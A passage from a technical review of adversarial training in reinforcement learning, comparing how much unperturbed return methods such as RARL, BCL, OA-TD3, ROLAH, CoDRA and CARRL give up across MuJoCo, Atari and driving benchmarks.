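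The paper shows an extreme case in a small grid with a goal and several fatal cells. Robust value iteration, a standard method for computing the best policy against a worst-case adversary, produced a policy so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal.

The proposed remedy limits how much damage an attack may do in each situation. Let Q_clean be the best return available after an action with no attack, and Q_worst the best return available under the strongest attack in the budget. A reward-preserving attack must leave the agent able to earn at least

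(1 − α) · Q_worst + α · Q_clean

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the adversary can do its worst, and at α = 1 it can do no damage. On the bridge, where a small push is ruinous, the limit forces the adversary to be gentle. On open ground it can attack much harder.

An agent trained against the strongest attack within this limit ranks its actions by roughly the same mixture of clean and worst-case return. It therefore gives up the action with the best clean return for a safer one only if

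improvement in worst-case return > α/(1 − α) × loss of clean return

The full rule has a correction term because the attack can't always lower the return exactly to the limit. Without that term, the safer action at α = 0.6 has to improve the worst-case return by more than 1.5 times the clean return it gives up.

For example, suppose the bridge route earns 10 points without an attack and 2 in the worst case, while the detour earns 8 and 4.5. Taking the detour lowers clean return by 2 points and raises the worst-case return by 2.5. At α = 0.6, the agent would switch to the detour only if the worst-case gain exceeded 3 points, so it keeps using the bridge. At α = 0.5, the threshold falls to 2 points and the agent switches.

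As α approaches zero, so does the improvement in worst-case return required to offset a loss of clean return. An agent trained only for the worst case will therefore give up any amount of clean return for the slightest gain in worst-case return. This is probably the clearest explanation of how a strong adversary can cause a large penalty even when training works perfectly.

The rule also matters when the budget is so large that the strongest attack reduces every action to the same minimum return. The researchers prove that for any α above zero, the best clean policy is then still optimal under the limited attack. At α = 0, every action looks equally bad and the learning signal disappears.

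### Why training often starts with a small budget

An untrained agent can't do the task even without interference, so a moderate adversary may be enough to keep its return near the minimum. Fischer, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that attacks during training can prevent learning altogether, especially when the input is as large as an Atari screen. Raising ε slowly from zero gives the agent time to learn the task first. SA-DDPG, for instance, trains without the regulariser for the first half of its 2 million steps, raises ε to the target over the next quarter, and holds it there for the last quarter.

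Raising the budget gradually isn't always enough. Wu and Vorobeychik raised it by 1/255 at a time on Atari games, starting each phase from the previous phase's agent, so one bad phase could ruin the starting point for every later one. By the time training reached the target budget, the agents performed extremely poorly.

### Sweeps over the training budget

The reward-preserving paper, published in January 2026, tested directly how the penalty depends on the training budget by training the same HalfCheetah agent at several budgets. After 20 million steps of training, a SAC agent trained for another 30 million under observation attacks, with three random seeds per setting. The paper measures an attack's magnitude by its Euclidean length, so the values aren't comparable with ε in the other MuJoCo papers.

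Agents trained at one fixed attack magnitude did best when tested at that magnitude and less well against much weaker or stronger attacks. A clean episode is an attack of magnitude zero, so it is far from the training conditions of an agent trained only on strong attacks. The DDPG agents attacked on every step had the same weakness. Agents trained on attacks that varied uniformly in magnitude did well over a wider range.

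The reward-preserving agents did best overall with α = 0.6. They had higher returns than the uniformly trained agents in clean episodes and under attack. The paper presents these returns only as graphs, which show how the methods rank but not the exact penalties.

The advantage may not come from adapting the attack to the situation. At each step, the method finds the largest magnitude that is acceptable according to its critic, then draws the actual magnitude from an exponential distribution with 99% of its probability below that value. The average draw is only about 22% of the acceptable maximum. That maximum was at most 0.3, so the average attack was no larger than about 0.065, compared with 0.15 for magnitudes drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.3. The agents may have kept more clean return simply because most of the attacks in training were weak. Training another agent with exponentially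 distributed magnitudes that don't depend on the situation would test this, but the paper has no such comparison.

On Atari, Wu and Vorobeychik trained agents at budgets far above the usual 1/255. Their method, bootstrapped opportunistic curriculum learning (BCL), also raises the budget ε in steps of 1/255, but it can train several agents in each phase and carries only the best into the next. It scores each agent by adding its clean return to the average of its attacked returns at the current and previous budgets. One version goes through every step, and another skips budgets that the agent can already withstand.

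The table compares the clean returns of the version that goes through every step with those of simpler training. Penalties are relative to the undefended DQN.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | 21.0 | 33.9 | 1325.5 | 43,390 |
| Single training budget | 20.8 (1.0%) | 32.4 (4.4%) | 1271.0 (4.1%) | 39,890 (8.1%) |
| Budget raised in steps, no selection between phases | 21.0 (0%) | 32.8 (3.2%) | 1311.0 (1.1%) | 47,925 (−10.5%) |
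| BCL, every step | 21.0 (0%) | 34.0 (−0.3%) | 1285.5 (3.0%) | 45,815 (−5.6%) |

The BCL agent still won every Pong match 21 to 0 at ε = 25/255, where the agents from both simpler methods lost every match by the same score. On Freeway it kept about half its clean return at 20/255. On BankHeist and RoadRunner it was much weaker at 15/255, scoring 250.5 and 6,335.

These small penalties result partly from selection. BCL favours agents with high clean return in every phase, so a run that became robust by giving up clean return was less likely to be kept. The results in the other two rows were also selected. Wu and Vorobeychik tried several values of ε for the single-budget agents and reported the most effective. They reported the best point during training for the stepwise agents, because the final agents performed so poorly.

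BCL agents also trained on far more frames than the undefended DQN, which had 6 million. Each BCL training run takes 4.5 million frames. Raising the budget from 3/255 to 25/255 in steps of 1/255 takes 22 phases, or 99 million frames even with one run per phase.

The BankHeist results show some sign of a trade-off between robustness and clean return at large budgets. Wu and Vorobeychik also trained an agent with RADIAL's loss until its performance began to fall, then switched to altered screens. It scored 961.5 at 15/255, nearly four times the score of the BCL agent in the table, and its clean penalty was 8.3%, compared with 3.0% for that agent. But the version of BCL that skips steps scored 586.5 at 15/255 with a penalty of 1.4%, so the more robust agent didn't always lose more clean return.

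The learning rate can matter as much as the budget. When Wu and Vorobeychik switched to training on altered screens in RoadRunner, their usual learning rate caused a significant drop in clean return, which they avoided by using a rate one thousand times smaller. At the usual rate, the penalty would have looked like the effect of a large ε.

The Atari results show that agents trained at 15 to 25 times the usual budget can lose less than 10% of their clean return if the researchers are able to discard bad runs. The results are much less informative about how much a single ordinary run would lose at those budgets.

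### Comparing tasks

To compare how much return robust training loses on simple and complex bodies, the next table lists SA-PPO's penalties in Zhang's two papers with the number of sensor readings and the budget for each task. The total alteration is the Euclidean length of the change when every reading moves by ε, which is ε times the square root of the number of readings.

| Task | Readings | ε | Total alteration | SA-PPO penalty |
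|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.25 | −17% to −11% |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 0.21 | −6% to 3% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 49% |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 1.58 | 25% |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 1.45 | −26% to −21% |

The number of readings doesn't determine the penalty. Humanoid has the most readings and the largest gain. Walker2d and HalfCheetah have the same number, but SA-PPO lost almost nothing on Walker2d and about half its clean return on HalfCheetah. Total alteration doesn't explain the pattern either, since it is nearly the same for Ant and Humanoid.

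The budget fits the losses better, because the only two large ones are on the tasks with ε = 0.15. But each task has only one budget, so the task itself, rather than ε, could be responsible. HalfCheetah might lose just as much at 0.05, perhaps because running fast with that body requires precise reactions. Training SA-PPO on Walker2d at 0.15 and on HalfCheetah at 0.05 would help separate the two effects, but neither paper includes those runs.

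The DDPG results for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant show the opposite pattern. The always-attacked agent lost the smallest share of its clean return on Ant, which had the largest budget of the three (0.2, compared with 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d). However, the undefended Ant agent performed poorly to begin with, so there was less return to lose.

The same percentage loss can also mean different things on different tasks because each task awards points differently. Hopper gives one point per step for staying upright and Humanoid gives five, while HalfCheetah gives none. Over a full episode of 1000 steps, an agent earns about 1000 points on Hopper and 5000 on Humanoid for survival alone. If an undefended agent slowed to half its speed without falling, it would lose about 50% of its return on HalfCheetah and 34% on Hopper. On Humanoid, where the undefended agent earned about 5650 points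 in a full episode without a fall, it would lose only 6%.

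## Training against altered actions and dynamics

An agent with perfect sensor readings can still fail if wind pushes it or a motor delivers less force than commanded. To prepare agents for this, researchers train them with an adversary that alters their actions or the physics of the environment. The effect on clean return varies even more than it does for observation attacks. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, it ranges from a 24% gain to an 87% loss.

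### RARL

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains the agent in a zero-sum game against an adversary, whose reward is the negative of the agent's. At each step, both observe the true state. The agent chooses the forces at its joints, the adversary chooses a disturbance, and the simulator applies both. As in ATLA, the two take turns learning, each against a fixed version of the other.

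Unlike an observation adversary, the RARL adversary can push on parts of the body where the agent has no motor. In Hopper, it applies a force to the foot, and in HalfCheetah, it pushes the torso and both feet. The trained Hopper adversary held the body back while it was in the air and reduced the foot's grip when it landed.

Pinto's group trained both players with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that also limits how much each update can change the policy. The baseline was trained with TRPO alone. The table gives the clean return of the best agent from 50 training runs of each method.

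| Task | Undefended TRPO | RARL | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 | −6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | 1.1% |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 | 0.7% |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 | −8.0% |

Averaged over all 50 runs, RARL's clean return was higher than TRPO's on all four of the harder tasks, including Swimmer and Hopper, where its best agent scored slightly lower than TRPO's. Its runs also varied much less on Hopper. RARL therefore seems to have prevented bad runs on Swimmer and Hopper without raising the best return an agent could reach. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of runs on Walker2d normally produce a stable walk, so a method that fails less often can have a much higher average.

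The two methods may not have given the agent the same amount of training. Both ran for 500 iterations on the harder tasks, but one RARL iteration can contain several updates of the agent, and the paper doesn't report how many.

### Taking over or blending the action

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) gave an adversary partial control over the agent's actions. They defined two versions of the problem as Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. In both, a is the agent's action, ā is the adversary's action, and α, between 0 and 1, is the adversary's strength.

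- Probabilistic (PR-MDP): the environment executes ā with probability α, and a otherwise.
- Noisy (NR-MDP): the environment executes (1 − α)·a + α·ā at every step.

Suppose α is 0.1, the agent chooses a force of 0.6 and the adversary chooses −1. In the probabilistic version, the applied force is 0.6 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. In the noisy version, it is always 0.44. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot.

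When α is 0, both versions are ordinary reinforcement learning. At any higher value, the agent trains to maximise its disturbed return, and clean return isn't part of the objective. This can lower clean return. In the noisy version, for example, the agent has to output 0.78 to get a force of 0.6 against the adversary. If it still outputs 0.78 without the adversary, it uses 30% more force than it needs.

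Tessler's group nevertheless found that its MuJoCo agents did better than ordinary ones even without a disturbance. The group suggests that action robustness acts as an implicit regulariser, steadying learning as an added penalty term would.

A later paper, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, instead reports large losses for these methods when retrained with the settings that Tessler's group recommended. Its baseline was TD3, an improved form of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. The table gives clean returns over at least ten training runs, with penalties in brackets. The last two rows are the paper's own method, OA-TD3.

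| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended TD3 | 3155 | 3953 | 5548 | 9745 |
| PR-MDP or NR-MDP, whichever scored higher | 2865 (9.2%) | 2616 (33.8%) | 705 (87.3%) | 1461 (85.0%) |
| TD3 with random action noise | 2887 (8.5%) | 3830 (3.1%) | 5330 (3.9%) | 11,167 (−14.6%) |
| OA-TD3 without gradient surgery | 3073 (2.6%) | 4227 (−6.9%) | 5587 (−0.7%) | 10,458 (−7.3%) |
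| OA-TD3 | 3618 (−14.7%) | 4725 (−19.5%) | 6228 (−12.3%) | 12,088 (−24.0%) |

The action-robust agents lost the most clean return on Ant and HalfCheetah, where they also scored lower than undefended TD3 under the strongest attack, with 56 against 719 on Ant and 676 against 2941 on HalfCheetah. They had failed to learn these two tasks well. On Walker2d and Hopper, they gave up clean return but gained some robustness, beating TD3 under the same attack by 1070 to 740 and by 806 to 621.

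Part of the loss may also come from a weaker underlying algorithm. The paper doesn't specify which algorithm the retrained methods used. If it was DDPG, TD3 is a hard baseline to match, since undefended DDPG did badly on Ant and Walker2d in the 2020 tests by Zhang's group.

### Training for the worst action without an attack

OA-TD3, where OA stands for "optimal adversary-aware", never exposes the agent to an attack during training. As in WocaR, a separate critic estimates what an adversary could do. Its target is

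r + γ · min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)

where δ is the change to the action and ε is the most the adversary may change it. The agent then chooses actions that maximise

ω · Q(s, a) + (1 − ω) · Q_adv(s, a + δ\*)

where Q is the ordinary critic and δ\* is the most damaging change. The researchers set ω between 0.4 and 0.6, so clean return keeps about half the weight.

The two critics often produce conflicting gradients for the policy. When this happens, a step called gradient surgery removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Without this step, clean return was 10% to 15% lower on all four tasks. Robustness and clean return therefore conflict during training, but much of the loss of clean return depends on how the algorithm handles the conflict.

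The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. If the printed margins are standard errors, the gain is 3.4 standard errors on HalfCheetah, two on Walker2d, and about one or less on Hopper and Ant. A PPO version, OA-PPO, gained 7.3% on Hopper, 8.8% on Walker2d and 5.8% on Ant, each less than one standard error. All seven results are gains, which chance alone would rarely produce, but the researchers adjusted ε and ω for each task.

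OA-TD3 also learned faster than TD3, whereas ATLA's agents learned more slowly than undefended ones. On Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, OA-TD3 matched TD3's final clean return after 425,000 to 501,000 of its one million training steps. Part of its gain could therefore disappear if TD3 trained for longer. The PPO baseline on Ant certainly had room to improve, since its score of 2964 is little more than half the lowest PPO score on that task in the four papers compared earlier.

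The undefended SAC agent in the VALT paper is a harder baseline to beat. OA-TD3's clean return is 19% below SAC's on Walker2d and 10% above it on HalfCheetah. If the two groups set up the tasks in the same way, the HalfCheetah gain is the more convincing one.

The researchers also varied ε during training on Walker2d, always testing against attacks of strength 0.2. Agents trained at about 0.2 did best under weak attacks, and agents trained at higher values did best under strong ones. Raising ω to 0.6 also helped against weak attacks. Clean return would probably follow the same pattern as return under weak attacks, but the sweep doesn't include it.

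### Agents that rely on their adversary

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) explains why an agent trained against a single adversary can overfit to it. In the paper's example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the adversary behaves predictably, the robot learns to lean into the wind it expects at each point. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may become unstable.

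Results from Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, fit this account. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents while an attacker changed both engine commands at every step. They limited the sum of the two changes for one set of agents and the Euclidean length for the other. The Euclidean limit allows more interference in total. The table gives the average scores.

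| Agent | No attack | Sum-limited attack | Length-limited attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.21 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Trained on the sum-limited attack | 2.21 | 2.39 | – |
| Trained on the length-limited attack | 1.74 | – | 2.00 |

Both defended agents did better under attack than without one. The first matched the undefended agent's clean score, and the second had a penalty of 21%. Scores varied between episodes by about 0.5 to 0.6, so differences of 0.18 and 0.26 are reliable only if the group tested many episodes. Both agents show the same pattern, though, and the always-attacked DDPG agent on Walker2d also did better under its training attack than in clean episodes.

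Tan and colleagues suggest that the attacks put the agent in situations an ordinary agent never explores, where it found better ways to land. That could explain the 2.39, but the agent should then also land better without an attacker, and the defended agent's clean score was no better than the undefended agent's. More likely, the agents had adapted to the attacker's push.

For example, the agent could have learned to rely on the attacker to turn off its main engine, which stops at any command below zero. If the attacker tended to push that command down, the agent might leave the engine running after landing when the attacker was absent, and so keep losing points.

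Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) found a clear loss in a second study from the same laboratory, *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained an adversary to steer a small robot away from its goal and towards another one, then continued training the robot's agent under this attack. The extra training raised the number of times the agent reached its own goal under attack from about once per episode to 5.7, but lowered it from 11.5 to 9.4 without an attack, a loss of 18%. When the two goals were further apart, the loss was 19%.

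This agent lost performance despite having more training than the one it started from, so too little training can't be the reason. The researchers call its clean performance comparable, which seems generous for a loss of nearly a fifth. They also trained agents from scratch against the adversary, but those agents never became robust, and the researchers suspect that very strong attacks leave too little to learn from.

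### Training against several adversaries

As a remedy, Vinitsky's group proposed RAP (robustness via adversary populations), which trains the agent against several adversaries. Each episode uses one adversary picked at random, and no other adversary learns from that episode. For example, if a walking agent learns to lean against a north wind, an adversary that applies a south wind can exploit it. The agent should eventually learn a careful walk that works in either wind, which ought to help in still air too.

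Vinitsky et al. chose their training settings by average return across changed masses and frictions, so those settings may not be the best for unperturbed return.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, argue that adversarial training can also make agents too pessimistic. For example, if the adversary can give a helicopter physically impossible properties, the controller will sacrifice performance in real conditions to prepare for them. Their method, ROLAH, keeps ten adversaries and trains the agent on its average return against the three that lower its return most. RAP averages over all its adversaries, while ordinary worst-case training uses only the worst one.

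For example, suppose one policy earns 10, 60 and 70 points against its three worst adversaries, and another earns 20, 30 and 40. Worst-case training ranks the second policy higher because its lowest score is 20 rather than 10, while ROLAH ranks the first higher because its average is about 47 rather than 30.

Dong's group compared these methods using TRPO and the same kind of forces as in RARL. The table gives clean returns on the paper's normalised scale and the penalties relative to the undefended agent.

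| Agent | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended TRPO | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| RARL | 0.79 (−1.3%) | 0.72 (6.5%) | 0.84 (1.2%) |
| RAP | 0.84 (−7.7%) | 0.76 (1.3%) | 0.43 (49.4%) |
| ROLAH | 0.95 (−21.8%) | 0.87 (−13.0%) | 0.84 (1.2%) |

Dong and colleagues conclude that training with adversaries improves clean return, but it did so in only four of the nine comparisons. RARL gained 6.9% on HalfCheetah in its original paper but lost 6.5% in their experiments, and its gain on Walker2d disappeared. However, the Walker2d scores are so noisy (ROLAH's is 0.84 ± 0.44) that a loss of 1.2% on that task can't be distinguished from chance.

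With TRPO, RAP lost 49.4% of its unperturbed return on Walker2d, which is too much to dismiss as noise, and it was no more robust than the undefended agent. Against the worst adversary, RAP scored 0.34 and the undefended agent scored 0.36. When Dong's group repeated the experiment with PPO, RAP lost only 4.3% on Walker2d. The large loss therefore seems to come from RAP training badly with TRPO on this task.

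ROLAH is the only method in the table that made agents much more robust on every task without a noticeable loss of clean return. Its worst-case score rose from 0.42 to 0.84 on Hopper, from 0.16 to 0.52 on HalfCheetah and from 0.36 to 0.68 on Walker2d. With PPO, its gains in clean return were smaller, at 9.0% on Hopper and 4.3% on Walker2d. RARL had the same clean return as ROLAH on Hopper in the PPO experiment, so ROLAH's extra adversaries did not increase clean return there.

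ROLAH may also have trained on more data. It collects a separate batch of episodes for each of the three worst adversaries and updates the agent on all of them. The paper doesn't make clear whether the listed batch size of 4000 applies to each adversary. If it does, the agent learned from three times as much experience per update as an undefended agent with one batch, which could partly explain the gains on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

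### Adversaries that choose physical parameters

Other methods let the adversary set physical parameters such as mass and friction directly. In M2TD3, a max-min version of TD3, the critic takes these parameters as an extra input, and the agent trains for the worst values in a given range. Time-constrained robust MDPs also limit how quickly the parameters can change. A robot's weight doesn't jump from one step to the next, so an agent that prepares for such jumps may be needlessly cautious.

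Average return over the parameter range, a common measure for these methods, differs from clean return because the normal mass and friction are only one point in the range. An agent can raise its average by doing better with heavy bodies and worse with the normal one. Vinitsky's group makes a similar objection to domain randomisation, which trains the agent on random parameter values without an adversary. Such an agent may give up performance at some values to do better at others.

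### Making large disturbances less attractive

An adversary that only wants to lower the agent's return has every reason to push as hard as it can. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, change this incentive in a method called CoDRA. They measure performance as cost, where lower is better, and their adversary maximises

total cost / total squared disturbance

Doubling every push quadruples the squared disturbance, so the adversary benefits only if the cost more than quadruples. This favors a small push at a bad moment for the agent over constant heavy pushing.

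CoDRA was tested on two balancing tasks, with 20 training runs per method and DDPG used throughout. The table gives average costs on InvertedPendulum with no disturbance and under the largest constant force tested.

| Agent | Clean cost | Cost under force |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 |
| Undefended DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.78 | 53.59 |
| Random force during training | 1.45 | 41.01 |
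| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 |
| PR-MDP | 4.24 | 43.33 |
| NR-MDP | 8.17 | 34.66 |

Percentages would be misleading here because the baseline cost is close to zero. NR-MDP's clean cost is 13 times the baseline's, but the increase is about a quarter of what the largest force added to the undefended agent's cost. Both action-robust agents also did worse than undefended DDPG under that force, so they lost clean performance without gaining protection against it. These results, from a second research group, are further evidence that the two methods can lose a lot of clean performance, and here the baseline uses the same underlying algorithm.

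CoDRA's higher clean cost is much less certain. Its standard deviation across runs was 3.92, compared with 0.44 for RARL, which suggests that a few bad runs raised the average. Lee and Lee found no statistically significant difference between the two.

The result was very different on InvertedDoublePendulum, where the agent balances two linked poles and a fall adds 10 to the cost. The average clean cost was 0.08 for CoDRA and about 2.4 for undefended DDPG. CoDRA's agents never fell in clean episodes, while the undefended agents' cost suggests that they often did. All the agents trained for only 100,000 steps, a tenth of what TD3 had in the 2025 experiments. The gap is good evidence that CoDRA learns to balance sooner, but DDPG might catch up with longer training.

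### Better exploration or too much caution

Researchers have offered two explanations for these results. The first is that an adversary improves exploration by forcing the agent into situations it would rarely reach alone. An agent that has recovered from many pushes can also recover from its own mistakes. The second is that an adversary makes the agent overcautious, so it keeps guarding against a threat that is absent in clean episodes.

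The results for RARL over 50 runs and for CoDRA on the double pendulum fit the exploration argument best. In both cases, the adversary physically disturbed the defended agents during training, and they had fewer failures. The argument doesn't explain OA-TD3's gains, since its agents never experienced an attack. Tessler's group suggested that its own methods may work as regularisers, and OA-TD3's second critic may do the same by favouring actions that remain good when slightly altered.

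If exploration were all that mattered, random disturbances should help about as much as an adversary does. They sometimes come close, but extra disturbance seems to help only on some tasks. On HalfCheetah, random action noise gave TD3 about 60% of OA-TD3's gain. On the double pendulum, a random force lowered the clean cost to 0.91, achieving nearly two thirds of CoDRA's improvement. But the same action noise reduced TD3's clean return by 3% to 9% on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and the random force more than doubled the clean cost on the single pendulum.

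Overcaution should lower clean return and raise attacked return, as PR-MDP and NR-MDP did on Walker2d and Hopper. In the 2025 paper's maze, the TD3 agent took a path close to the walls, where a small error could cause a collision, while the more cautious OA-TD3 agent took a longer path farther from them. The longer path loses some return when nothing pushes the agent, as does the detour around the narrow bridge.

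The two arguments can both be right, because exploration affects how well the agent learns and caution affects what it learns to do. Exploration should matter most when the undefended agent still has a lot to learn. The loss from caution should remain even when training is long and successful. The robot study by Lee and colleagues comes close to testing this, because the agent already performed well before adversarial training and still lost 18% to 19%.

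The best RARL agents gained unperturbed return rather than losing it. The best of 50 RARL runs beat the best of 50 baseline runs by 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d. Comparing the best runs removes most of the effect of bad luck in the baseline, but the gains could still reflect unequal training or a baseline that hadn't finished learning. A longer TRPO run without an adversary would help to settle this.

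## Driving tasks

Driving agents can crash, leave the road or wait at a junction until time runs out, so driving studies usually report several measures. The most common are the success rate (the share of episodes in which the car reaches its destination without a crash), the collision rate and the average speed. Adversarial training can worsen unperturbed performance on one of these measures without worsening it on the others.

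Return alone can mislead in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) because the reward gives collisions little weight. At each step, the car earns its speed divided by the maximum of 15 m/s, and it loses one point if it collides. A car that averages 13 m/s earns 0.87 points per step, so a collision deducts little more than one step's reward. With 30-step episodes, an agent that crashes in one episode in ten would lose, on average, only 0.1 of about 26 points per episode, plus whatever it misses if the crash ends the episode early.

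Return can also hide slow driving. If the episode ends when the car completes its turn, a slower car receives less reward per step but drives for more steps, so its return depends mainly on the distance covered. Wei and colleagues report success, collisions and speed, but not return.

### Slower but safer left turns

Criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL) trains a car to turn left across oncoming traffic in the traffic simulator SUMO. The car observes 26 numbers that describe its motion and the six nearest vehicles, and it controls only its acceleration.

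The adversary alters these observations in at most five of the 30 steps. The adversary is a PPO agent, and at each step it decides whether to attack and which acceleration to provoke. A gradient search then finds the alteration that best provokes that acceleration, as in PA-ATLA. The adversary earns reward only for collisions, so unlike a RARL adversary, it gains nothing by merely slowing the car down.

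The driving agent uses SAC. It stores attacked and ordinary steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store, because attacked steps would otherwise be rare. A constraint keeps its behaviour on altered observations close to its behaviour on the true ones. The agent and the attacker take turns training, as in ATLA.

CARRL and plain PPO both succeeded in every clean episode. The difference is in driving efficiency (DE), which the paper defines as the car's average speed over an episode. PPO averaged 12.97 m/s and CARRL 10.98 m/s:

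(12.97 − 10.98) / 12.97 = 15.3%

At those speeds, CARRL takes 18% longer to cover the same distance. Wei and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for more cautious and stable driving.

SAC is the fairer baseline because CARRL builds on it. SAC averaged 12.81 m/s and crashed in 10.8% of clean episodes. CARRL was 14.3% slower but crashed less often.

An earlier method from some of the same researchers lost much less speed on the same manoeuvre. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the adversary also earns reward only for collisions, but it can alter every observation. The agent, IGCARL, trains under two constraints. One keeps the agent's actions similar on true and altered observations. The other, meant to protect clean driving, limits the collision risk that the adversary's critic predicts for the agent's actions on true observations.

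The table gives clean success rates and average speeds from both papers. SAC-Lag and FNI are designed for safe driving without an adversary, and DARRL is an earlier adversarially trained agent.

| Agent | Success, 2025 | Speed, 2025 (m/s) | Success, 2026 | Speed, 2026 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 13.05 | 100% | 12.97 |
| SAC | 100% | 13.11 | 89.2% | 12.81 |
| TD3 | 74.4% | 13.04 | 87.3% | 12.76 |
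| SAC-Lag | 100% | 13.12 | 96.3% | 12.68 |
| FNI | 100% | 12.76 | 100% | 12.62 |
| DARRL | 98.5% | 12.78 | 81.7% | 12.73 |
| IGCARL | 100% | 12.57 | – | – |
| CARRL | – | – | 100% | 10.98 |

IGCARL was 3.7% slower than PPO and 4.1% slower than SAC, but much more robust. At ε = 0.05, it succeeded in 87.2% of attacked episodes, compared with 1.0% for PPO and 6.5% for SAC. CARRL succeeded in 95.6% at the same ε, but against a different adversary, so these results don't show whether it is more robust than IGCARL.

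In the 2026 tests, FNI completed every turn without an attack at 12.62 m/s, so an agent didn't need to drive as slowly as CARRL to be safe in those conditions. CARRL's low speed probably helps under attack, because a car that approaches the junction slowly has more time to recover from a wrong acceleration. At ε = 0.03, the adversary made PPO speed up to 13.40 m/s, and PPO crashed in 82% of episodes. CARRL crashed in 3.7% under the same attack.

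The two papers report different baseline results. SAC never crashed in the 2025 clean tests, so CARRL would have no safety gain over that agent. DARRL's success rate is 1.5% below PPO's in one paper and 18.3% below it in the other, although its speed is only about 2% lower in both. The two papers use different models for the surrounding drivers and different batch sizes, which could explain some of the discrepancy.

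Luck in training could explain more of SAC's 10.8-point deficit. Wei and colleagues describe five training runs per method and 500 test episodes per run, but an average over 2500 episodes can't equal the 96.33% they list for SAC-Lag. That average and its spread of 6.35 match three runs, two with no failures and one with 89% success. If SAC also had three runs, its average has a standard error of about five points, so its deficit is only about two standard errors. CARRL's loss of speed is much more certain, because average speed varied by only 0.01 m/s between its runs and 0.05 m/s between SAC's.

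Wei and colleagues also trained a version of CARRL with no limit on the number of attacks. In clean episodes, it crashed more and succeeded less often than the version limited to five attacks. They blame a shortage of clean experience during training. The DDPG agents that Zhang's group attacked at every step had the same problem, which adds to the evidence that frequent attacks during training can harm clean performance.

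### Disturbed steering and acceleration

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. An adversary could alter the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values. They compared undefended TRPO with RARL and with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the opponent's latest version.

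In the zero-sum versions, the adversary almost always did best by pushing as hard as it could. Some cars became too cautious, some never recovered from early failures, and others learned to handle only the maximum push. The researchers added a bonus for the adversary whenever it kept a disturbance below the limit. While the car is still weak, a gentle push hurts it about as much as a hard one, so the adversary takes the bonus. As the car improves, the adversary gains more from pushing harder than it loses by giving up the bonus.

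The paper doesn't test the cars undisturbed, so it doesn't measure how much unperturbed return any of these methods lose. The closest evidence comes from the start of a test in which a new adversary learns to attack each trained car. Before that adversary had learned much, the TRPO car had a high reward and no collisions. The car trained by NFSP with the bonus had no collisions at any point in the test.

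Another test imitated a real vehicle by applying random disturbances and limiting how quickly the steering could change. The adversarially trained cars earned less reward than TRPO, and many also crashed more often. NFSP with the bonus was safer than TRPO and earned only slightly less. The results were similar when the distance between the axles varied.

In these tests, Ma and colleagues measure efficiency by the reward with the collision part removed. Speed contributes at most 0.5 points per step, while staying within 5 cm of the lane's centre earns 3 points. A car could therefore lose most of its "efficiency" by steering slightly less exactly, without driving any slower.

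The adversarially trained cars also had less training data, because the researchers matched training time instead. If the batch sizes count simulation steps, TRPO trained for 60 million steps, while the RARL car started from a TRPO car trained for 20 million steps and trained for only 8 million more. This imbalance is the reverse of the one in the Atari comparisons, and it could account for part of the loss.

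### Minimising regret in highway traffic

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, report unperturbed return on four simulated driving tasks: a highway, a merge, a roundabout and an intersection. The agent earns reward for time in the fast lane and must avoid collisions. The adversary slightly shifts the positions of nearby vehicles in the agent's observations.

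Their methods, called RAD, minimise regret, which is the difference between the agent's return without an adversary and its return with one. Checking every possible adversary would take too long, so they add up a simpler quantity at each step:

R(z, a) − min over s ∈ N(z) of R(s, a)

Here z is what the agent observes, a is its action, and N(z) is the set of true situations that could have produced the observation. Suppose accelerating earns 1 point if the gap ahead is as large as it looks, but −1 if the next car is slightly closer, which gives accelerating a regret of 2. If braking earns 0.3 in both cases, the agent brakes because braking has zero regret.

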